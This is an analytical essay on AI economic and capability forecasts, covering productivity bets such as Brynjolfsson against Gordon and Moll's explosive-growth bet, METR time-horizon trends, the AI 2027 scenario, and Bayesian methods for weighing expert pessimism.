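AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because it reaches customers over the internet, on computers they already own, and doesn't need new wires or buildings. It might also help firms reorganise, which electric motors couldn't do. If old firms are too slow, new ones that rely on AI from the start can take their customers, as long as regulators allow it and customers are willing to switch.

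The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Better models can fix unreliable software and might redesign an office's work, but they cannot shorten a clinical trial much or make a patient trust a machine. Waymo's record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It carried passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel in 2019 but planned to serve only ten cities by the end of 2026.

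The timescale of "decades" also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast hard to test early. Nothing that happens before 2030 could confirm it, though a sudden jump in productivity could show that it was wrong.

### Gordon against Brynjolfsson

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has long argued that today's inventions matter less than electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) describes his view that the slow growth of recent decades is not temporary. Economies barely grew before 1800, and he thinks growth might become that slow again. He expected the pandemic to raise productivity only a little, by making firms do more online.

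Erik Brynjolfsson, who runs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, bet against Robert Gordon on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are only $400, and in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) he calls it "more of a reputational bet". One input to Acemoglu's forecast was a customer service experiment from Brynjolfsson's research. Acemoglu used the average gain of 14%, while Marketplace quoted the gain of as much as 34% that some workers achieved.

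Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, puts growth in output per hour at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. The next release, on 5 November, raised this to 2.2%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth was 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

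Growth of 1.8% a year adds up to 19.5% over ten years. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year for the first six and three-quarter years, for a total of about 16%, so Brynjolfsson needs only about 1% a year from now until the end of 2029 to win. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put growth in the business sector at 1.1% a year for 2010–2019, the slowest decade on record. Gordon wins only if growth over the next three years is about that low or lower.

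Brynjolfsson could still lose the bet. Productivity growth over three years varies a lot, and there could be a recession or a large revision to the data. The November release changed annualised growth in the second quarter alone from 1.4% to 2.1%. But in early August, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance, which now looks too cautious. A probability above 80% seems more reasonable. Brynjolfsson did not claim victory when *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* discussed the bet, although the article's title implies it.

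A win for Brynjolfsson would be poor evidence that AI had transformed the economy, because the threshold is low. American productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947, so he can win with slightly below-average growth. Gordon's own research with Sayed also suggests that the threshold is low. Firms shed an unusual number of workers in the recession of 2008–09, which temporarily raised output per hour, and then slowed its growth by rehiring through the 2010s. Gordon and Sayed estimate that without this effect, productivity would have grown by 1.9% a year in that decade. If they are right, underlying growth was already above the threshold before ChatGPT was released.

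The timing doesn't point clearly to AI either. Marketplace reported productivity growth of 2.7% in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI than do now. Growth slowed to 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic trend of 2.5%, which would rival growth during the computer boom of 1997 to 2005, but notes that immigration may have affected the figures.

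These data can't settle whether Acemoglu was right. His estimate amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and in 2025 annualised business productivity growth swung from −1.0% in one quarter to 5.2% in another. Even an effect ten times larger would be hard to see in a year or two of such figures. Syverson (2026) compares AI to the engine, electricity and the computer, but leaves open whether AI will speed up productivity growth as they did. In earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he gave a reason why the data might mislead at first. Firms that adopt a new technology spend years retraining people and reorganising work. Statisticians count the hours but mostly miss the value of the investment, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. The theory is plausible, but optimists could also use it to explain away disappointing figures for years.

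### A bet on explosive growth

Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, has bet against something much more dramatic. On 14 August 2026 he proposed a bet on the social network X, and within two days he and Andrew Ho had agreed terms with the philosopher William MacAskill, the machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. They wrote the terms down in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026):

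- MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier.
- MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.
- The data come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate for that quarter decides, and later revisions don't reopen the bet.
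- Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.
- The loser adjusts the payment for inflation. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

Because the bet compares GDP per person with its previous peak, a recovery from a slump does not count as explosive growth. Suppose GDP per person is $70,000, falls to $58,000 in a deep recession and recovers to $68,000 a year later. It has grown by 17% in a year but is still 3% below the peak, so Moll and Ho would not have to pay. For the optimists to win from a peak of $70,000, GDP per person would have to reach $80,500 within a year. A similar recovery happened on a smaller scale in the pandemic, when US output in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year before but only slightly above its level at the end of 2019.

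The optimists stake $60,000 in total to win $240,000, so they need a 20% chance of winning (60,000/300,000) to break even on average. Moll and Ho need an 80% chance.

If the optimists are betting to make money, they probably believe the chance is well above 20%. They get paid only if the country has suddenly become much richer, when an extra $100,000 may be worth less to them. Ho would lose $200,000 then, but his other investments may have soared. MacAskill's case is a little different because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

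American output per person last grew by 15% in a year during the Second World War. Matching that growth with the same workers and equipment would require the economy to cut its costs by about 13% in one year, roughly twenty times the saving Acemoglu expects over ten years. The usual argument for explosive growth is that AI would expand the workforce. If AI could do every job, including building more computers and robots, companies could add machine workers as fast as they could manufacture them. But that would require robots that can work in factories and on building sites, as well as power stations and chip plants, which now take years to build. Even people who expect AI to match humans at desk work well before 2033 therefore have good reason to think the sceptics will probably be right.

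Acemoglu's forecast could be badly wrong even if Moll and Ho win their bet. Growth of 6% a year would raise output per person by half in seven years, far more than Acemoglu forecast, without coming close to triggering the bet.

### Revenue, adoption and output in 2026

Sceptics' forecasts look least accurate on revenue. By mid-August 2026, the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI had passed $105 billion, far more than forecasting panels had expected. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue alone near $70 billion, up from about $6 billion at the end of 2024.

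Even so, $105 billion is only about 0.3% of an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year, and some of the customers are abroad. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from what the economy gains. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI that saves it $1.2 million, the firm gains $200,000. But if the AI company spends $1.3 million on chips, electricity and staff to provide that AI, the economy as a whole loses $100,000. Chip sales are an even less direct measure of the benefits, since they reflect what AI companies expect to earn later.

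AI revenue is still some evidence against Acemoglu's estimate. A 0.66% gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the mid-2030s, and customers are already paying two companies half that amount. They are unlikely to keep paying unless they think they get at least that much value. If the cost of providing AI keeps falling, his estimate will probably prove too low.

Adoption has grown more slowly than revenue, but it is rising steadily. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about spring 2031. That would be faster than electric motors spread, though a firm counts as a user even if one employee drafts a few emails with a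 chatbot. Revenue can rise much faster than adoption because a small number of heavy users, especially programmers, pay for most of it.

Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it had a reason to prefer a higher figure.

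AI should have had its largest effect by now in programming, but a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang shows how much of the gain can disappear before it reaches customers. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, they found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly. With those increases, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. Measuring AI's economic effect by the amount of code would therefore exaggerate it several times over.

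The evidence on jobs is more worrying for people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track American employment by age and occupation. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. AI may not explain the whole gap, because technology companies hired heavily in the pandemic and then cut back, and software jobs are among the most exposed.

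If AI did cause most of the gap, anyone who bet that it would have no measurable effect on jobs by 2026 has lost. That doesn't refute Acemoglu's estimate, which was about productivity. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo have long warned about "so-so" automation, technology just good enough to replace a worker but not good enough to raise output much. A company that replaces a junior employee with slightly cheaper software adds almost nothing to productivity, but the employee still has to find another job. The fall in labour's share of business output is consistent with this. According to The Tribune, the share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been drifting down since about 2000, long before language models could replace workers.

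## Why do forecasts about AI miss, in either direction?

Four mistakes account for many of the missed forecasts about AI. Forecasters assume the current method's limits will last, misjudge a growth rate, treat one task as a sign of general intelligence, or mistake a demonstration for a dependable product. Sceptics have often been wrong because of the first mistake, and optimists because of the last.

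### The optimists' record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His deadline passed in 1985, and still no robot can do a hotel cleaner's job. His chess forecast was closer. In 1957 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and it took forty.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He expected software to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

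Hospitals use software to read scans, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. One study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. Software that halved that time would free 18% of a radiologist's day, which a growing number of scans could easily fill.

Recent optimists have missed much shorter deadlines. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and marked only one, Marcus's forecast about his bet with Brundage, as simply correct. In 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, which Taylor graded as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems as competently as he could. That prediction was also false. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-range predictions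 are more likely to be optimists, so these twelve predictions don't show how accurate optimists are in general.

Musk has since said that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". His dates for self-driving cars also slipped. Brooks quotes a 2019 article reporting that in 2015 Musk promised complete autonomy by 2017, and that in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years.

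The best-documented optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual with predicted progress on each measure and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the prediction. Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90%, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used 75%. The scenario's 33 months would stretch to 51 at 65% of the predicted pace, finishing in mid-2029, or to 44 at 75%, finishing at the end of 2028.

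The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace if the group averages by category, or 75% if it averages the individual predictions. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. A pace of 65% is a small miss by Simon's standards, though the scenario's boldest claims are about 2027 and these grades don't cover them.

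At the end of 2025, the group's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was well below the scenario's. By November 2026, the scenario's forecast looked much better. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The scenario had AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026, and the blogger Zvi concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality is several months ahead of it.

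That comparison is loose, because scores can grow faster for other reasons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic also made METR redact some of its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

### Limits that belong to one method

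David Levy expected that a computer would need conceptual progress to become chess champion, but faster computers were nearly enough. Taylor made a similar mistake in 2023 about a word puzzle. The puzzle asks for 20 words, with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. Taylor thought a model might solve it but would probably fail on a similar puzzle that people find easy. Language models at the time usually answered without first writing a draft in which they could count the words and correct mistakes. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, arrived the next year, and Taylor names them as the main reason the prediction failed.

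But a method's limits can also last for decades. Brooks's history of neural networks starts with a mathematical model of neurons in 1943. The standard artificial neuron dates from 1960, but neural networks did not overtake other software at labelling images until 2012. A sceptic in 1970 would have been right to predict that they would not do this within forty years, but wrong to predict that they never would. Both predictions would have rested on the same weakness, so a sceptic can describe a limit correctly and still have little idea how long it will last.

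Optimists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a method's fastest progress will continue indefinitely. Brooks describes a "gold rush" after a technique first works in the laboratory, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts that the unusually fast recent progress of language models will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies devote a sizeable share of their computing to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

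### Small errors in a growth rate

METR's time horizon is the most cited measure of how fast AI is improving. METR first times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then gives each task to an AI system six times and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which P = 1/2. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

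Over 24 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 2^(24/7), or about 11 times. If it doubles every four months, it grows 2⁶, or 64 times. Forecasters had no obvious way to choose between rates like these, since METR (2026) reported three different ones in a single update in January:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth if it continues for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
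| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 290 times |

The errors look much smaller when the forecast is a date. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A working month is 167 hours, five doublings away. AI would reach that length in October 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in July 2027 if it doubled every four. So two forecasters whose predictions of the horizon in two years differ sixfold may differ by only 15 months about when it will reach a working month.

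Cotra made an error of this kind in her 2020 model of when AI would transform the economy. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200% a year instead. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times better at the first rate and 243 times better at the second. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

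Forecasters can also guess too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had one of under four hours. According to Zvi, Greenblatt then guessed too low by expecting AI to speed up research by only 15–30% in 2026.

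METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. METR (2026) added in March that errors in the human times might be inflating the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

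The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which nearly triples the implied growth over two years.

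Each doubling of AI time horizons may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier move in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

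### One task as a sign of general intelligence

Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI must be further away than Urmson's self-driving cars, because a machine with human-level intelligence could surely drive. In a survey of 18 people whose average date for AGI was 2099, he answered 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

The argument is logically valid, but it covers only machines that can do everything a person can. It gives no reason to expect slow progress from machines that cannot drive, and AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad before anyone sold a Level 5 car. The argument also doesn't show that self-driving requires AGI. A reader replied that full self-driving would need something close to complete AGI, and Brooks said he wasn't sure. Waymo runs self-driving cars without AGI by using lasers, a restricted area and remote staff, though it has not reached Level 5.

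Optimists go wrong when they treat a machine's success at one task as evidence that it can do everything else that a person who can do that task can do. Hinton inferred from AI's ability to read scans that it would replace radiologists. METR's time horizons for software can mislead in the same way. METR (2026), a list of the measure's limits by one of its main developers, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software.

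Still, sceptics cannot dismiss every success as the work of a narrow program. Google's silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad came from specialised programs that needed the problems written in a formal mathematical language. A year later, Google won gold with a version of its general language model, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. No specialised program had won gold by then, although researchers had been developing them for years.

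### Demonstrations and dependable products

Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and one error ruins the job, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An audience that watches this agent for only ten steps will probably see no errors. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing the whole job correctly rises to 90%. To complete 99% of such jobs, the agent would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

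This is why a car can drive well for an hour and still be years from driving without a human, as the companies that made the 2017 promises discovered. When a Tesla enthusiast offered to show Brooks how well his car drove on the motorway, Brooks replied that average performance does not include the rare cases, and that these were delaying deployment.

The assumption of independence is often wrong, though. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails, but a long job made up of steps it always gets right could succeed every time.

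Agents can also correct themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) credits part of the growth in time horizons to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes. If the agent in the example corrected nine out of ten of its errors, its success rate would rise from 37% to 90%.

Data from real work show how much the required reliability matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, and drawing METR's curve through them, gives rough horizons for each month:

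| Required success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon doubled in about five months at 50% reliability but hardly grew at 80%. The 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's estimate of 16 minutes, which adjusts OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He says that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

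Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to what an AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers may give their agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow roughly the same trend as horizons at 50%, but OpenAI's figures suggest that this may not hold for real research.

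Unreliable AI can still save time if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours and checking an AI's attempt takes *c* hours. A person who tries the AI first, and does the task by hand if it fails, spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average, where *p* is the AI's success rate. This saves time on average when *p* is greater than *c*/*H*, so even a perfect AI saves no time if checking takes as long as the task. For a four-hour task with a half-hour check, a success rate above 12.5% is enough.

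This may help explain why revenue beat the forecasts while reliability disappointed. Programmers can run code to see if it works, but nobody can easily check a driverless car's decisions before it acts on them. According to METR's list, some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Even in programming, checks can miss errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take a person substantial effort to correct.

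### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (1 August 2026), Brooks gave rough durations for the four processes he had distinguished in January.

| Process | Time, according to Brooks | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, 1943 to 2012 |
| Hype | Can spread within about a year | "AI agents" in advertisements on San Francisco buses |
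| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012; self-driving cars, shown on a German motorway in 1987 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Brooks points out that copying software costs nothing, yet businesses take decades to reorganise around it because some wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change. Hardware also needs factories, suppliers and customer support. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own research. He contributed 40 years ago to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots, but it took 30 years to start becoming practical.

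A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone had made in all of his examples. But he chose the examples, and other technologies have spread quickly. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and about three-quarters of American adults had a smartphone by the end of 2016. His dates also depend on which milestone he uses. Linux took 21 years to win over Microsoft, which sold a competing product, but it was running a large share of the world's web servers by about 2000.

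The essay is most useful as a warning to optimists about driving, radiology and humanoid robots, where working demonstrations came years before large-scale use. It is much less useful against a sceptic's typical error, because it gives no way to tell when the research stage will end. It could also fail a test by 2031. If half of American firms use AI by then, as the Census Bureau's figures suggest, that will have taken less than nine years from the release of ChatGPT, though Brooks could argue that only firms that have rebuilt their business around AI should count.

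### Can anyone tell in advance which forecasts will fail?

These explanations are too easy to apply afterwards. The sceptic can be said to have underestimated a growth rate or overlooked a new method if AI arrives early, and the optimist to have been fooled by a demonstration if it arrives late. An explanation is useful to a forecaster only if it indicates the direction of the error beforehand.

Past misses suggest that AI will tend to beat forecasts on tasks whose results a computer can check, and fall short of them on tasks that need hands, judgement or unsupervised reliability. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works best when software can mark millions of attempts. The rule fits Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones, of which only dishwashing and driving are clearly unmet. It also fits the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who were far too pessimistic about the Putnam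 competition and too optimistic about laundry. But these cases can't confirm the rule, because they are the ones that suggested it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on some capabilities and weaker results on judgement, as the rule predicts. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

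OpenAI's figures fit this explanation less well. Its agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but on only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, although code is much easier to test than a memo. People may be more lenient when they judge a memo. Revenue also fits less well, because forecasters underestimated it even though it depends on customers using AI.

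Any such rule should also stop working as forecasters learn it. By the end of 2024 their median forecasts for benchmarks were close to the results. Epoch AI adds that people who expect AGI late don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. They may just doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, in which case high scores give them little reason to change their minds.

Changes in growth rates are the hardest to foresee. METR notes in its list of limits that the AI Futures Project's model is very sensitive to a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets. Changing this parameter can move the date of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. The project's own forecasts moved later during 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated programmer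 earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the group moved its dates earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo and his colleagues follow these trends as closely as anyone, but they could not tell in advance which way their next revision would go.

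## How much weight should an expert's pessimism get?

An expert's prediction that a machine won't arrive by 2030 should change a reader's mind a lot only if the expert rarely makes such predictions about machines that do arrive by the stated date. Few sceptics of AI have published enough forecasts for anyone to check this. Their pessimism therefore usually justifies a modest adjustment to the reader's own starting estimate, which matters more.

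### How often does she say it?

Suppose a reader thinks a machine has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and an expert then says it won't. Suppose also that she has made forecasts about 200 other machines, of which 100 arrived by their date and 100 did not. She doubted 90 of the machines that did not arrive in time, but she also doubted 60 of those that did. Her pessimism was right 90 times out of 150, so the reader should raise the chance of non-arrival from 50% to 60%. If she had doubted only 20 of the machines that arrived in time, she would have been right 90 times out of 110, and the reader should raise it to about 82%.

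Bayes' rule extends this to readers who don't start at 50%. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds of non-arrival after hearing her = odds before × (share of non-arrivals she doubted ÷ share of arrivals she doubted)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. It is 90/60, or 1.5, for the first version of the expert and 90/20, or 4.5, for the second.

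| Reader's chance of non-arrival beforehand | After an expert with a ratio of 1.5 | After an expert with a ratio of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

The starting figure must not already include her opinion, or the reader will count it twice.

A habitual pessimist gives much stronger evidence when she isn't pessimistic than when she is. The first version of the expert stayed silent about 10 of the machines that failed to arrive and 40 of those that arrived, so if she declines to say "not by 2030", the chance that a machine won't arrive by then drops from 50% to 20%. By this reasoning, David Levy's remark in 1978 that a program might become world chess champion "within a decade or two" deserved more attention than any of his earlier pessimistic remarks about chess programs.

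A list of correct predictions is not enough to work out these rates. If remote assistance counts as driverless, Brooks got six of his seven settled driving forecasts right, but only one of the seven things arrived before his date. One arrival is far too few to show how often he says "not yet" about something that is coming. Someone who said "not yet" about everything would have the same score and a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

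How a reader came across the expert also matters. If a journalist wanted a sceptical quotation and would have found a sceptic whatever the truth, the quotation should not change the reader's view at all.

The rates probably differ between capability and deployment, though nobody has measured either. A capability can arrive with little warning because one laboratory has had a good idea. Coulom, who knew computer Go as well as anyone, expected a wait of ten years, but it took less than two. Large deployments usually follow visible signs, such as factories, permits, trial services and falling prices. An expert who watches for these signs will often stop saying "not by 2030" before she is proved wrong, which makes her doubts about deployment more informative.

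That advantage disappears in long-range forecasts. In 2018 Brooks could see no such traces when he ruled out a San Francisco-style taxi service before 2032, but in July 2026 he could count cities when he said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. The starting odds also differ. Large deployments within a few years are rare, so it usually makes sense to start near the bottom row of the table before considering anyone's forecast.

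### Correcting a known bias

Some experts state probabilities, and a reader who knows that these have been too low can raise them. Adding a fixed number of percentage points doesn't work, because 15 points added to 90% makes 105%. The usual solution is to shift the log-odds, which for a probability *p* are

L = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose a forecaster gave each of eight machines a 10% chance of arriving, and two of them (25%) did. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20 and those of 25% are −1.10, so the correction adds 1.10 to the log-odds of her forecasts, which triples the odds. A new forecast of 5% would become 14%, and one of 50% would become 75%.

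This adjustment can easily overcorrect. If the machines' arrivals were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each of eight machines a 10% chance would see two or more arrive 19% of the time, so the supposed bias may just be bad luck. A cautious reader might apply half the shift, which turns 5% into 8%.

Forecasters may also have already corrected for their earlier misses. The median predictions for AI benchmarks in 2025 were almost exact on two benchmarks and too high on a third, so a reader who raised them a lot to account for earlier misses would have made all three less accurate.

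Forecasters may be biased in one direction on one subject and in the opposite direction on another. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. On average, participants overestimated how many countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and underestimated how many borders would change, although the error about borders was statistically clear only at five years. Anyone who noticed the first error and lowered all the forecasts would have made the ones about borders worse. Similarly, experts' excessive pessimism about mathematics is a poor reason to move their predicted dates for robots earlier.

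### Several failures with one cause

The four AI results that surprised forecasters in the 2022 tournament all came from the same advance in language models, so they are weaker evidence of a bias than four unrelated surprises would be. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of related sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

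The simplest case assumes that all the errors are about the same size and that every pair has the same correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has variance σ², the average of *n* errors has variance

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more of the same sort hardly helps, because *m* approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. A thousand would count as about 1.4. The 0.7 is a guess, but the result is similar for any high correlation.

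The same formula applies to a group of sceptics. Suppose four experts each say "not by 2030", each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the reader starts with a 50% chance of non-arrival. If the experts' errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁴, or 5.1, and the chance would rise to 84%. If they have all read the same papers and worked on the same robots, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the combined ratio is only about 1.5^1.3, or 1.7, and the chance rises to 63%. One more sceptic with unusual evidence, such as someone who repairs the robots, can add more information than the rest of a conference panel.

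### Who bets, and on what terms

A bet seems more trustworthy than an interview because the bettor can lose money, but bettors also choose which bets to accept. Caplan had won every bet he made before he bet on AI, and that record may partly reflect his choice of bets.

People who find someone to bet against tend to have unusual views. A reader of Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) doubted that a marketplace for such bets would help him, because on almost every issue there would be people on either side of him who would rather bet with each other. An average of public bettors' opinions will therefore underrepresent people in the middle.

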